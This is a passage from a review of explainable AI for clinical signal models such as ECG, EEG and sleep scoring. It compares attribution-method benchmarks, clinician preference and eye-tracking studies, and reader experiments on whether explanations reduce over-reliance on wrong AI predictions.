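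1 / (α₁² + α₂² + … + αₙ²)

The effective number equals n when the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one window dominates. In the earlier four-window example, with weights of 0.043, 0.319, 0.319 and 0.319, it is 3.3. If an hour of recording has 360 windows and an effective number of 358, changing the neighbours can hardly affect the score, so the tests below will detect no effect.

| Change | If scores or accuracy change | If they stay the same |
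|---|---|---|
| Bar neighbours that overlap the window | Near-copies had influenced the weights, so the old lists overstated how often patterns recur | The patterns may really recur, or the weights may have been almost equal |
| Replace the retrieved neighbours with random windows | Close matches affect the result, and accuracy shows whether they help | The particular matches are not a reason for the result, and the screen shouldn't present them as one |
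| Shuffle the weights among the windows | If accuracy falls, the weights help. If only individual scores change, they alter patients' results without improving them overall | The weights add nothing, and a plain average would be simpler |

In the second test, the program has to recompute each window's support from its similarity to the random windows. These similarities will usually be lower, but the recording's score changes only if some windows lose more support than others, because lowering every support by the same amount leaves the softmax weights unchanged.

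Over all possible shuffles of the weights, each window receives every weight equally often, so the average score is the plain mean of the window scores. In the four-window example, the real weights give 0.26. The shuffles give 0.26, 0.43 or 0.46, depending on which window receives the small weight, and average 0.40, so the real weights lower this recording's score by 0.14. The team should report the average size of this change over all recordings and how many recordings cross the decision threshold.

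All three tests can reuse the window scores from one trained network, so differences between training runs don't affect the comparison. That matters for RAxSS, whose AUC differed from the equal-weight version's by far less than the spread between runs. But RAxSS also uses its window weights during training, and the network may have adapted to them. If shuffling the weights lowers accuracy, the team should train a network with equal window weights from the start before attributing the drop to retrieval.

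### Where the benchmarks disagree

Turbé and colleagues compared six attribution methods on three types of network and three datasets: their synthetic signals, recordings of a car component, and 6,877 ECGs, of which 1,857 showed right bundle branch block. They replaced more and more of the top-ranked points with noise and measured the average proportional fall in the network's score. Shapley value sampling was best or joint best in eight of the nine combinations. On the ECGs, its average fall was 0.62 for the transformer, compared with 0.16 for a random ranking. The order of the other methods depended on the network. DeepSHAP was best for the convolutional network on ECGs, at 0.47, but its result for the LSTM was only 0.16, compared with 0.33 for integrated gradients.

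They also tested whether the size of an attribution is meaningful. If a map gives some points 10% of the total positive attribution, replacing those points should cause 10% of the fall that comes from replacing all positively attributed points. No method followed this rule. A clinician can use such values to rank segments but shouldn't read them as percentages of the prediction.

Fan and colleagues tested six methods on hospital records, which contain diagnosis codes and laboratory results instead of waveforms. Three networks each predicted death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The researchers counted how often each method beat the others on the combined score described earlier, using about 1,000 samples per task. Integrated gradients beat the random ranking in all nine combinations of network and task. A method that weights attention by its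 gradients works only on networks with attention, so it could be tested on only six combinations. It beat the random ranking in all six and beat integrated gradients in four. LIME and DeepLIFT each lost to the random ranking in three of nine. These counts don't measure the size of each win. One of the networks also predicted length of stay with an accuracy of only 24%, compared with about 58% for the other two.

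Some of these results contradict those of Turbé and colleagues. DeepLIFT beat random in all nine of their combinations, while KernelSHAP did worse than random in four of the nine, but never in the tests by Fan and colleagues. The KernelSHAP result may be partly due to the number of inputs. Each synthetic signal has 3,000 values, and estimating a separate Shapley value for each from a limited number of samples is very difficult. Grouping the values into segments should make the estimation easier.

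Fan and colleagues advise against KernelSHAP and LIME partly because they are slow. For all 137,778 samples in the mortality task, KernelSHAP would take an estimated 300 hours and LIME 64. That is too slow for a large audit, but it is only about eight seconds per sample for KernelSHAP and two for LIME, which could be acceptable when a clinician wants to check one result.

Pandey and colleagues designed TimeSliver, a network that adds up features from short segments and passes the total through one linear layer, so that it can calculate each segment's contribution. They compared it with 12 other methods on four synthetic datasets and three real ones, including sleep EEGs from 20 healthy people. For the real data, they kept a growing share of the top-ranked points, retrained four types of network each time and measured the area under the accuracy curve. Their table reports the area for the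 first 20% of points, where the maximum is 20.

| Method | Planted waves | Planted quiet stretch | Sleep EEG | Animal sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSliver | 0.94 | 0.99 | 14.52 | 11.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.59 | 0.73 | 14.24 | 8.34 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.61 | 0.54 | 13.63 | 8.15 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.37 | 0.12 | 10.47 | 10.52 |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 0.67 | 0.54 | 9.38 | 9.89 |
| Random | 0.35 | 0.08 | 9.33 | 9.06 |

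Integrated gradients was almost as good as TimeSliver on sleep EEG but worse than random on animal sounds. Weighting attention by gradients did no better than random on sleep EEG, though it performed best for Fan and colleagues, who used a different formula. TimeSliver's lead is also hard to interpret because its attributions explain TimeSliver itself, while most of the other methods explain a convolutional network. TimeSliver may score better because it relies more closely on the planted pattern, not because its explanations are more faithful.

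Yeo and colleagues show that rankings can change even when the data and the network stay the same. They removed the top-ranked measurements from 48-hour intensive-care stays in three ways: deleting them, replacing them with the median for that measurement, or replacing them with the patient's nearest value in time. The table gives the average change in the prediction for two of their five networks. A larger change is better.

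| Method | Network 1: delete | Network 1: median | Network 1: nearest | Network 2: delete | Network 2: median | Network 2: nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.197 | 0.092 | 0.086 | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Attention | 0.191 | 0.085 | 0.053 | 0.038 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.067 |
| Learned mask (Dynamask) | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.019 | 0.252 | 0.076 | 0.034 |
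| Random | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.007 |

The paper's main result, that the sparse autoencoder came first on four of the five networks, holds only for the nearest-value rule. The autoencoder came first on two networks when the program deleted measurements and on one when the program used medians. With medians, it did worse than random on the second network in the table. Yeo and colleagues suggest that this network mixes information from different measurements too thoroughly for their method.

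Each rule measures something different. Deletion includes the effect of having taken the measurement at all, which can be informative because staff order more tests for sicker patients. The median rule measures the effect of an unusual value, and the nearest-value rule measures the effect of a recent change. Integrated gradients did best with medians, probably in part because Yeo and colleagues also used medians as its reference input. A team should choose the rule that fits its clinical question before seeing any results, and also report results from at least one other rule.

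In the same study, Yeo and colleagues also scored explanations by clinical severity. They used SOFA, a standard score for organ failure, to label which measurements indicated severe illness, and calculated how well each method ranked those above the rest. Chance is 0.5, and the best result for each network was between 0.59 and 0.63. They rightly call this plausibility, since a program that marked abnormal values without using the network could score very well. The severity score and the removal test can rank methods differently. On one network, a method called WinIT had the best severity score, 0.61 against 0.59 for the sparse autoencoder, but removing its top-ranked measurements changed the prediction by only 0.030, compared with 0.076 for the sparse autoencoder.

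Removing the dictionary's patterns tests the autoencoder more directly. Yeo and colleagues switched off 26 of the 64 selected patterns. The predicted risk of death changed by an average of 0.170 when they removed the highest-ranked patterns and 0.099 when they removed patterns in random order. The random control is strict because it also draws from patterns already selected as important.

Integrated gradients is a reasonable starting point for a team choosing a method, since it beat random in most of these comparisons. But it failed on animal sounds, so it makes sense for the team to run the deletion test on its own network and recordings too.

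### How often researchers run such tests

*A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* (Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues, 2024) covers 213 studies. According to its abstract, 43% of them did not validate their explanations at all, 37% compared them with earlier literature, 11% involved clinical experts, and 11% used statistical or other computed measures. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues, 2025) cites the review's figures for missing validation and expert involvement.

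The last figure seems slightly too low. In the main text, 23 studies had expert evaluation (11% of 213) and 27 had computed measures (13%). Eight studies used two approaches, so the four shares should add up to about 104%. They add up to only 102% if the last figure is 11%, but to 104% if it is 13%.

Even 13% overstates how often researchers tested faithfulness. Some of the 27 studies deleted or shuffled the top-ranked features, but one instead entered the highlighted features into a survival model, which shows that they predict death but not that the network used them. The review covers scans and health records as well as ECGs, and its search ended in August 2023, so practice may have improved since then.

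Almost every explanation in the review passed its evaluation. Experts fully agreed with the explanations in 11 of the 23 studies and partly agreed in the other 12. Of all the studies that made any check, Salih and colleagues found only one whose explanation contradicted the check, which was a comparison with earlier findings. By contrast, established methods regularly did worse than random rankings in the benchmarks above. Researchers may be choosing lenient checks or not publishing failures.

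Cancer imaging has a similar gap. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* reports that 104 of 193 studies validated their explanations mainly through expert feedback, which measures plausibility, and only 10 relied on quantitative measures. Most of those measures assessed the model's predictions instead of its explanations.

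## What clinicians ask of explanations and whether they look at them

A faithful explanation is useful only if clinicians want it, can read it and look at it. Researchers have studied this by interviewing clinicians, asking them to compare displays and tracking their eyes as they work. The results don't always agree, and interviews are particularly weak evidence of what clinicians will do when treating patients.

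### What clinicians say they want

*Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 UK doctors about ECG software. They ranged from juniors to consultants and included cardiologists, emergency doctors and general practitioners. Most distrusted current ECG software's interpretations, and some had learned early in their training to ignore them. They were more hopeful about newer AI. Most said they had no particular need to understand how it reached a result, as long as high accuracy was guaranteed, and one emergency doctor said of clinical practice, "I actually want to know less".

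The same doctors liked pictures that used colour to show whether the QT interval was normal or prolonged. This is less contradictory than it seems, because the researchers had defined explainability as a full understanding of every step from input to output. A doctor can do without that and still want to know which part of the trace led to the result. One junior doctor described being "terrified" when a machine reported a STEMI, a serious type of heart attack, that the doctor could not find on the ECG. If the machine had marked the ST segment, the doctor would at least have had something to check.

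The condition about accuracy also matters because nobody can guarantee a classifier's accuracy for a particular patient. A classifier that is right 95% of the time still misclassifies one ECG in 20, and clinicians most need a way to check the result for those ECGs.

An anaesthetics trainee said that highlighting part of the trace showed that the system had detected it, which "automatically adds weight" to the system's conclusion. This inference is sound only if the highlighting is faithful, and a map that merely follows the height of the signal could add just as much weight. The pictures in the interviews came from a rule-based algorithm, but the doctors seemed to care little about how the software had produced them. Developers therefore can't count on clinicians to insist on faithful maps.

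Intensive-care staff were similarly relaxed about flawed explanations. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australia about software that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The participants saw two correct alerts, each with two lists of the three main factors behind it, produced by different explanation methods. For one patient, the vital sign that had triggered the alarm was at the top of the first list but missing from the second.

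The disagreement did not much concern the participants, provided the alert was accurate. That attitude is reasonable for this kind of alert, because the usual response is to examine the patient whichever factor heads the list. It would be riskier with a long EEG, where a neurologist might read only the marked stretch and miss a discharge outside it. All the alerts in the study were correct, so the interviews can't show whether staff would tolerate conflicting explanations of a false alarm, or use the conflict to recognise one.

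Twelve of the 14 participants said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own reasoning. This tendency favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, and would count against a map that correctly showed the model relying on a shortcut.

*Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) reports group interviews with four nurses and three resident doctors from an intensive care unit in Bristol. The clinicians wanted a short summary first, with the option to "click down and get deeper". They preferred a list of factors supporting a decision over an instruction, and one doctor worried that a list of three options would stop them from thinking of a fourth. They also wanted trends, since a single value can be normal for one patient and alarming for another. No consultants took part, and the participants discussed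 two imaginary patients instead of trying a working system. Their requests are a useful starting point for a design but don't show that it would work.

### What they choose when shown several displays

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten Italian clinicians three explanations of software that predicts whether a patient with COVID-19 needs hospital care. Five specialised in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. The first explanation was a bar chart of SHAP values, and the second was a small decision tree called AraucanaXAI, fitted around the patient's case. The third was a Bayesian network, a model that represents how the variables depend on one another and needs no post-hoc explanation. Each clinician judged ten real cases and rated how easy every explanation was to understand and how much it helped them decide.

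The SHAP chart was the most popular. The infectious-disease specialists chose it for 72% of cases and the emergency doctors for 44%. The emergency doctors chose the tree for another 36%, and one of them said it resembled the flowcharts they already had in mind. The only built-in explanation, the Bayesian network, had the lowest ratings, so an explanation that shows how a model works can still be hard to read. Pairs of clinicians who rated the same cases agreed poorly, with a weighted kappa below 0.4 for every pair and every method.

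Clinicians' preference for an explanation is also weak evidence that they will catch wrong predictions. The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half the predictions were wrong. They must therefore have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong predictions (72%), even if they accepted all 50 correct ones. They had been told that some would be wrong. But a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had decided during the pandemic, and many of these cases seem to have been borderline. The study also didn't record the clinicians' opinions before they saw the predictions and explanations, so it can't show that the explanations caused the agreement.

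*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) found a clearer preference among 15 German professionals, most of them cardiologists. They considered one patient with heart failure, whose risk a model had estimated from seven blood measurements.

| Explanation | Format | Mean rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Bar chart | 1.26 |
| Counterfactuals, small changes to the measurements that would alter the prediction | Table | 2.20 |
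| Anchors, conditions sufficient for the prediction | Written rule | 2.53 |

Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first, but seven had trouble understanding its values, at least until an interviewer explained them. One said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is". Participants also asked for normal ranges and changes over time. One cardiologist found an 83% risk uninformative without knowing whether it had recently risen.

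In both studies, SHAP was also the only explanation drawn as a simple bar chart, so the clinicians may have been choosing the chart rather than the method. An online survey of 206 clinicians instead compared three displays of SHAP values, a force plot, a bar chart and a heatmap, each adapted to show time. The values explained a model that used ten variables over seven hours to predict whether intensive-care patients would soon need intubation, a tube in the windpipe for mechanical ventilation. The clinicians answered comprehension questions and rated the displays, judging the heatmap the most useful and the best fit with their work. One probable advantage of the heatmap is that its grid can show all 70 combinations of variable and hour at once. The choice of display therefore matters even when the values are the same, though a survey can't show which display would work best on a busy ward.

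Clinicians have been less enthusiastic about saliency maps. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, reports that clinicians find them "somewhat helpful", mostly as reassurance, and that they seldom change a patient's management. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave saliency maps the lowest satisfaction score of the explanations they tried. One complained that the map showed which part of the image the software used but not whether its confidence was high. That study used surgical images, but the complaint applies equally to a highlighted ECG.

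The closest evidence on long recordings comes from *The goal of explaining black boxes in EEG seizure prediction*, by Pinto, Batista and colleagues (2023). They trained three kinds of model on five-second EEG windows to predict seizures at least ten minutes ahead, and discussed the explanations with ten data scientists and ten epilepsy clinicians. The most intuitive explanation was similar to a chart of window scores: a plot of the smoothed window predictions over time, with alarms and periods of sleep marked on it.

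The plot prompted useful questions, but it also made errors easy to excuse. For one false alarm, everyone accepted the suggestion that the brain had begun its transition to a seizure earlier than the researchers had assumed. That may be true, but the plot could not show it, and the clinicians could not check it because they can't see these early changes in an EEG. The simplest model predicted 13% of seizures on average and did better than chance in only five of 40 patients, so there was good reason to doubt its alarms.

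The explanations were more useful for finding faults. In one patient, five of the model's seven features measured very fast activity, which scalp electrodes capture poorly, so the clinicians suspected artefacts. Pinto and colleagues conclude that explanations in this field should serve mainly to improve the system by giving researchers hypotheses to test.

### Where they look

Clinicians' opinions of an explanation don't show whether they use it. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, fitted 19 intensive-care physicians with eye-tracking glasses in a hospital simulation suite. Each physician assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart, and prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed a recommended dose with four explanations,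 and the physician could change the prescription. The researchers had invented the six recommendations, making four safe and two dangerously high or low.

The physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one place) compared with 704 for safe advice. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. The physicians evidently noticed a problem with the advice, but there is no clear sign that they consulted the explanations to identify it.

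The study was too small to rule out a real increase of that size. It also used the same explanations for safe and unsafe advice about a patient, so studying them could not have helped a physician tell the two apart. The experiment can therefore show whether physicians look to explanations for help, but not whether a good explanation would have helped them.

Ratings did not match gaze either. After the experiment, the physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but the ratings did not correlate with the number of fixations for any of the four types. They gave the lowest rating, 1.4, to a list of influential training cases. Yet this list attracted the most gaze for its size, at 6.1 times the amount expected by chance, compared with 3.3 times for the ranking of input features. This is probably because the cases were mostly text, which takes longer to read than a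 chart. A long look can mean interest, difficulty or confusion, so eye-tracking data should be interpreted as carefully as questionnaire answers.

This gap between ratings and gaze is a reason to be cautious about favourable surveys. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, for example, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports on ECG beats increased their trust in the prediction. The survey did not test whether the cardiologists trusted correct predictions more than incorrect ones.

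None of the four explanations in the sepsis experiment, which concerned drug doses, pointed to a place in a signal. Clinicians may attend differently to explanations that do. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 medical students and doctors to look for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays. The AI's advice was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half the participants had a "View evidence" button, which opened a card naming the region to inspect and the signs to look for there.

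When the advice was wrong, participants with the button moved their gaze between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, against 6.0 for those without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer, 5.1 seconds rather than 4.3. The share of their time spent on the X-ray hardly differed, so they seem to have worked more slowly without shifting their attention towards the image. Even so, the result suggests that an explanation can prompt people to check the original evidence if it tells them where to look and what to look for. But an X-ray fits on one screen, and nobody has shown that the same card would work for an hour of EEG.

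### Designing the display

Time is the main constraint. Two of the clinicians in the study by Bergomi and colleagues thought aloud as they worked, and spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and over 30 on each decision tree. Talking probably slowed them down, but even at 30 seconds each, explanations for 100 ECGs would take 50 minutes. A cardiologist in *An Explainable AI Application (AF'fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients* said that doctors "honestly don't have that much time" to study ECGs and scores in detail. A list of ten similar segments is therefore a poor choice for the first screen.

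The layers that clinicians ask for correspond well to the steps of an evidence trail. One possible arrangement is:

| Layer | What it shows | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The result, the model's confidence, and the one or two windows that contributed most | With the result |
| Recording | Every window's contribution, plotted over time | After one click |
| Evidence | Similar segments or labelled cases, and an attribution map of the chosen window | When the reader wants to examine that window |

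Showing detail only on request saves time, but readers may not request it when it matters. In the X-ray study, participants with the button accepted wrong advice in 31% of cases without opening the card or using the viewing tools to examine the image more closely. Software could open the second layer automatically when the model's confidence is low, or when the equal-weight and similarity-weighted scores disagree, but neither rule would catch a mistake made with high confidence. For non-urgent recordings, the software could instead hide its result until the reader has noted a first impression, though that delay would be hard to justify in an emergency.

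The original signal has to remain available. Some of the UK doctors feared that processing would hide useful data, or that a highlight would distract them from the rest of the trace. A thin bar above the signal can mark a window without covering it, and a single key could remove all the markings. The display should also include the signal on either side of the window, so that a neurologist can compare a discharge with the background. An earlier ECG from the same patient would also allow comparison, and would show change over time, as several interviewees requested.

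*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of health professionals' views, reports that they prefer whole-number percentages and find decimals, negative values and totals other than 100% confusing. Bars that point left for evidence against a diagnosis and right for evidence in favour can show both without printing a figure such as −0.075. Rescaling an attribution map so that its values add up to 100% would be misleading, because the benchmark by Turbé and colleagues showed that the values can't be read as percentages of the prediction.

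The evidence that clinicians' need for explanations depends on seniority is thin. Participants in the study by Rahman and colleagues suggested that junior staff need explanations more, while senior staff mainly want them when a result is unexpected. However, only two of the 14 participants raised experience as a reason for needing explanations, and only three were junior. In the Italian study, the more experienced clinicians tended to agree with the software more often, including on a set of cases where half its predictions were wrong. With ten clinicians this could be chance, but it is a reason not to switch explanations off for senior staff by default. Everyone could have the same summary, with an optional note for trainees on what the marked feature means. Several UK doctors also worried that trainees would stop practising interpretation if the software always gave them the answer, so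 a training mode could have them mark the abnormal stretch before it shows the model's choice.

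## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

Clinicians may like an explanation and study it carefully without making better decisions. The direct test is to compare their decisions when they see the same prediction with and without the explanation. If a study instead compares clinicians who have an AI system with clinicians who have none, the prediction alone could account for any improvement.

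Researchers also need to report accuracy separately for the cases that the model gets wrong. An explanation that simply makes clinicians follow the model more often will help them when the model is right and harm them when it is wrong. Suppose readers classify 100 ECGs with the help of a model that misclassifies 10 of them:

| Cases | Number | Readers correct, prediction only | Readers correct, prediction and explanation |
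|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 90 | 72 | 81 |
| Model wrong | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| All | 100 | 78 | 84 |

With this explanation, the readers catch three of the model's ten errors instead of six. This is over-reliance, which means they accept wrong advice they would otherwise have rejected, and it defeats the purpose of checking an individual patient's result. A study that reported only the total would still count the explanation as a success.

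The explanation in this example raises readers' accuracy by 10 percentage points when the model is right and lowers it by 30 when the model is wrong. It would lower overall accuracy if the model's error rate rose above 25%, which could happen at a hospital whose patients or equipment differ from those in the training data. Even at the original error rate, where readers gain nine correct answers and lose three, patients may be worse off if the three lost answers are missed seizures and the nine gained ones are minor corrections.

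### Prototypes and non-expert EEG readers

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a reader study of ProtoPMed-EEG, the intensive-care model that compares an EEG with stored prototypes. The study recruited a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties, none of them EEG experts. Eight people classified the same 100 EEGs twice, two weeks apart, once with the AI and once without, and the order of the two conditions was randomized. With the AI, the screen showed the EEG, one similar prototype beside it, and a bar chart of the model's class probabilities.

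With the AI, average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and all eight readers improved. They agreed with one another on 62% of EEGs, up from 47%. They took an average of 32 seconds per EEG with the AI and 25 without it, but the difference is uncertain because Barnett and colleagues' preprint gives these times as 32 ± 3 and 25 ± 39 seconds. The readers recognised 45% of seizures without the AI and 65% with it, so they still misclassified about a third.

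Practice probably explains little of the gain. Five of the eight participants worked without the AI first, which slightly favours the AI condition, but nobody received feedback on their answers.

The study can't separate the effect of the prototype from that of the prediction, because no group saw the class probabilities without a prototype. A reader who knew little about these patterns could have done much better by choosing the class with the highest probability every time. The results are good evidence that this AI system helps non-experts, but they don't show that its explanations do.

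The choice of EEGs also limits how far the result applies to a hospital ward. The researchers selected samples on which experts strongly agreed, whereas two experts agreed only 52% of the time across the whole dataset. Clear cases make it easier to judge who was right, but clinicians are most likely to need explanations for ambiguous ones. The six classes were also equally common in the test, whereas readers would see a different mix of patterns in practice.

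### Transparent and opaque help for sleep scorers

Experts may gain less from explanations than novices do. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites an X-ray experiment in which experienced readers did not benefit significantly from explanations. In the paper's own study, eight professional sleep scorers marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep visible in an EEG. A neural network suggested where each arousal began.

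The scorers worked under four conditions, each with about three hours of sleep from a different patient. The AI's help included either suggestions alone (opaque) or suggestions with explanations (transparent). It was available either from the start or as a check after the scorer had marked the recording alone. F1 in the table measures agreement with the dataset's annotations, the same kind used to train the AI.

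| Condition | AI alone, F1 | Scorers with AI, F1 | Scorers' F1 relative to the AI's | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, from the start | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 18 minutes |
| Transparent, from the start | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 36 minutes |
| Opaque, later check | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 38 minutes |
| Transparent, later check | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 66 minutes |

The main result is that transparent help improved relative scores in the later check by about 30%, from 0.69 to 0.90 (95% interval 20% to 40%). This gain is reported as a median in the abstract and as an average in the results section. The scorers' actual F1 rose by only 13%, from 0.52 to 0.59. When help was available from the start, the relative gain was 8% and not statistically significant, and the actual F1 was lower with transparent help.

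Kraft and colleagues used relative scores, dividing each scorer's F1 by the AI's, because the AI performed differently on each recording. But the AI happened to do worse on both of the recordings with transparent help, which raises the relative scores for those recordings. A scorer who reached an F1 of 0.55 in both later checks would have a relative score of 0.73 with opaque help and 0.83 with transparent help, an apparent gain of 14% with no change in F1. The researchers warn that the relative score measures how closely scorers stick to the AI's proposals, not how accurate they are.

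Every scorer saw the same recording in a given condition, so no analysis can fully separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the patient. Rotating the recordings among the conditions would have solved this.

Even if transparency helped, we can't tell which part of it did. The transparent screen showed DeepLIFT attribution maps and a chart of the most influential channels, but also the AI's confidence at every moment, its decision threshold and the most likely start of each arousal. The confidence trace alone might have produced the whole benefit. The scorers rated it 8.5 out of 10 for helpfulness and the maps 8.4, and one missed having the confidence and threshold when working with opaque help.

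Scorers took about twice as long with transparent help as with opaque help, partly because the study required them to engage with the explanations, which they did faster as they became familiar with them. One scorer felt that transparent help was much faster. This was true when the help was available from the start, but in the later check the scorer took about twice as long with it.

### Whose standard the scorers moved towards

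The benefit of the AI itself depends on what counts as a correct arousal. Kraft and colleagues compared the scorers' work, before and after the later check, against two standards. The first was the dataset's own annotations, made by one expert per recording. The second was a consensus that combined those annotations with the eight participants' unaided marks.

| Average F1 | Dataset annotations | Consensus |
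|---|---|---|
| Scorers alone | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Scorers after the later check | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| AI alone | 0.70 | 0.51 |

The AI clearly improved the scorers' work by the dataset's standard, but it made no difference by the consensus standard, because the scorers found more of the true arousals (up from 69% to 84%) but also added more false ones. The AI seems to have moved them towards the conventions of the people who labelled its training data. A sleep laboratory that wants all its staff to follow one convention might value that, but it isn't evidence of more accurate diagnosis.

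The consensus is also a weak standard. Agreement among the scorers was barely better than chance, with a kappa of about 0.1, and the study judged participants against a consensus they had helped to create.

Doctors usually rely on the number of arousals per hour of sleep, so errors that cancel out in the total may not matter much. The average error in the count fell from 35 arousals to 21 after the transparent check and from 31 to 27 after the opaque check, but neither improvement was statistically significant. Scorers undercounted by about 24 percentage points less when they used the AI as a later check than when they had it from the start, but six of the eight scorers preferred to have it from the start.

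The scorers rarely used the AI to question their own marks. In the transparent check, half of them deleted no marks, and in the opaque check only one scorer deleted any. They mostly added what the AI suggested, even though only 35% of its suggestions were correct by the consensus standard. They rated their trust in the transparent AI at 8.8 out of 10, their trust in the opaque AI at 7.3, and their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4.

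Over-reliance can be hard to detect from a single good result. One scorer, given opaque AI help from the start, looked only at the AI's suggestions, accepted nearly all of them and finished in five minutes. This scorer's count was the most accurate in that condition because the AI did well on that recording. In the later checks, the same scorer's false arousals rose from 156 to 236 by the consensus standard.

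### When the advice is wrong

An experiment can measure over-reliance more directly by including wrong advice on purpose. *World of ScoreCraft* (Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues, 2025) did this with 16 sleep technologists, who assigned sleep stages to an hour of sleep. Standard equipment and a set that patients apply themselves at home had both recorded that hour. Each technologist scored each recording twice, at least a week apart, and in one of those two sessions saw a suggested stage for half of the 30-second epochs.

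All the suggestions came from one human technologist, although the screen attributed half of them to an AI. The researchers changed a fifth of the suggestions to the kinds of mistake that technologists commonly make. The table shows how often the participants' choices matched the majority view.

| Recording | No suggestions | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard equipment | 85.4% | 90.8% | 82.1% |
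| Self-applied equipment | 81.5% | 88.0% | 74.2% |

Wrong suggestions appeared to do more harm on the self-applied recording, probably because most participants had never scored that type of recording before. Accuracy did not differ significantly between suggestions labelled as coming from a human and those labelled as coming from an AI. The technologists seemed to notice some problems, since they spent slightly longer on epochs with wrong suggestions (2.2 seconds instead of 2.0).

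These figures probably exaggerate both the harm of wrong suggestions and the benefit of correct ones. Even before the researchers added errors, the human technologist's stages disagreed with the majority view in about 24% of epochs. Many of those epochs were probably ambiguous, and participants would have done worse on them even without a suggestion. Correct suggestions would have been more common on easy epochs. Comparing the same epochs with and without suggestions would remove this bias.

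The experiment included no explanations, so it can't show whether they would have prevented the errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested that in a larger study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, which asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays. Every clinician saw some predictions from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one. A random half also saw heat maps as explanations.

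| Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps may have reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, but the 95% interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The study therefore can't rule out a modest benefit. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points below their unaided accuracy.

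The heat maps often contained the clue that clinicians needed to reject the model's advice, but the clinicians were evidently unable to use it. One model rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older, and Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. A map that marks mains hum on an ECG could fail in the same way, because the reader has to recognise the hum and realise that the model should not be using it.

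The form of an explanation may also matter. According to Kraft and colleagues, a 2024 experiment by Prinster and others found that radiologists were more accurate when an explanation marked features of the patient's own X-ray than when it used prototypes. The radiologists were also more receptive to the AI's advice, which helps only if the advice is right. Neither the prototype study nor the sleep study compared the two forms, so it is unknown whether the same is true of EEG.

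*Interpretable Multimodal Zero-Shot ECG Diagnosis via Structured Clinical Knowledge Alignment* (2025) describes ZETA, a model that lists observations for and against a given rhythm diagnosis. Experts saw the twelve-lead ECG and these lists, but not the model's prediction, and decided whether the patient had the rhythm. One aim was to test whether the lists mislead experts when the model's prediction is wrong.

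Hiding the prediction stops experts from copying it, although a strongly one-sided list of observations could still reveal it. This design tests whether the observations are useful as diagnostic hints. In normal use, a clinician would see both the prediction and the observations, so it is still necessary to compare showing the prediction with and without them.

The review *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* warns that an appealing heat map can lead clinicians to accept a wrong ECG classification. The concern is reasonable, but the X-ray experiment doesn't directly support it. Heat maps in that experiment didn't protect clinicians from a biased model, but they didn't measurably increase the harm either. Testing the concern for ECGs would require showing clinicians the same wrong predictions with and without a map.

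### How many readings a study needs

An explanation usually has less room to improve accuracy than the prediction itself, so a study of explanations needs to be larger. For independent readings, the number that each arm of a study needs is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

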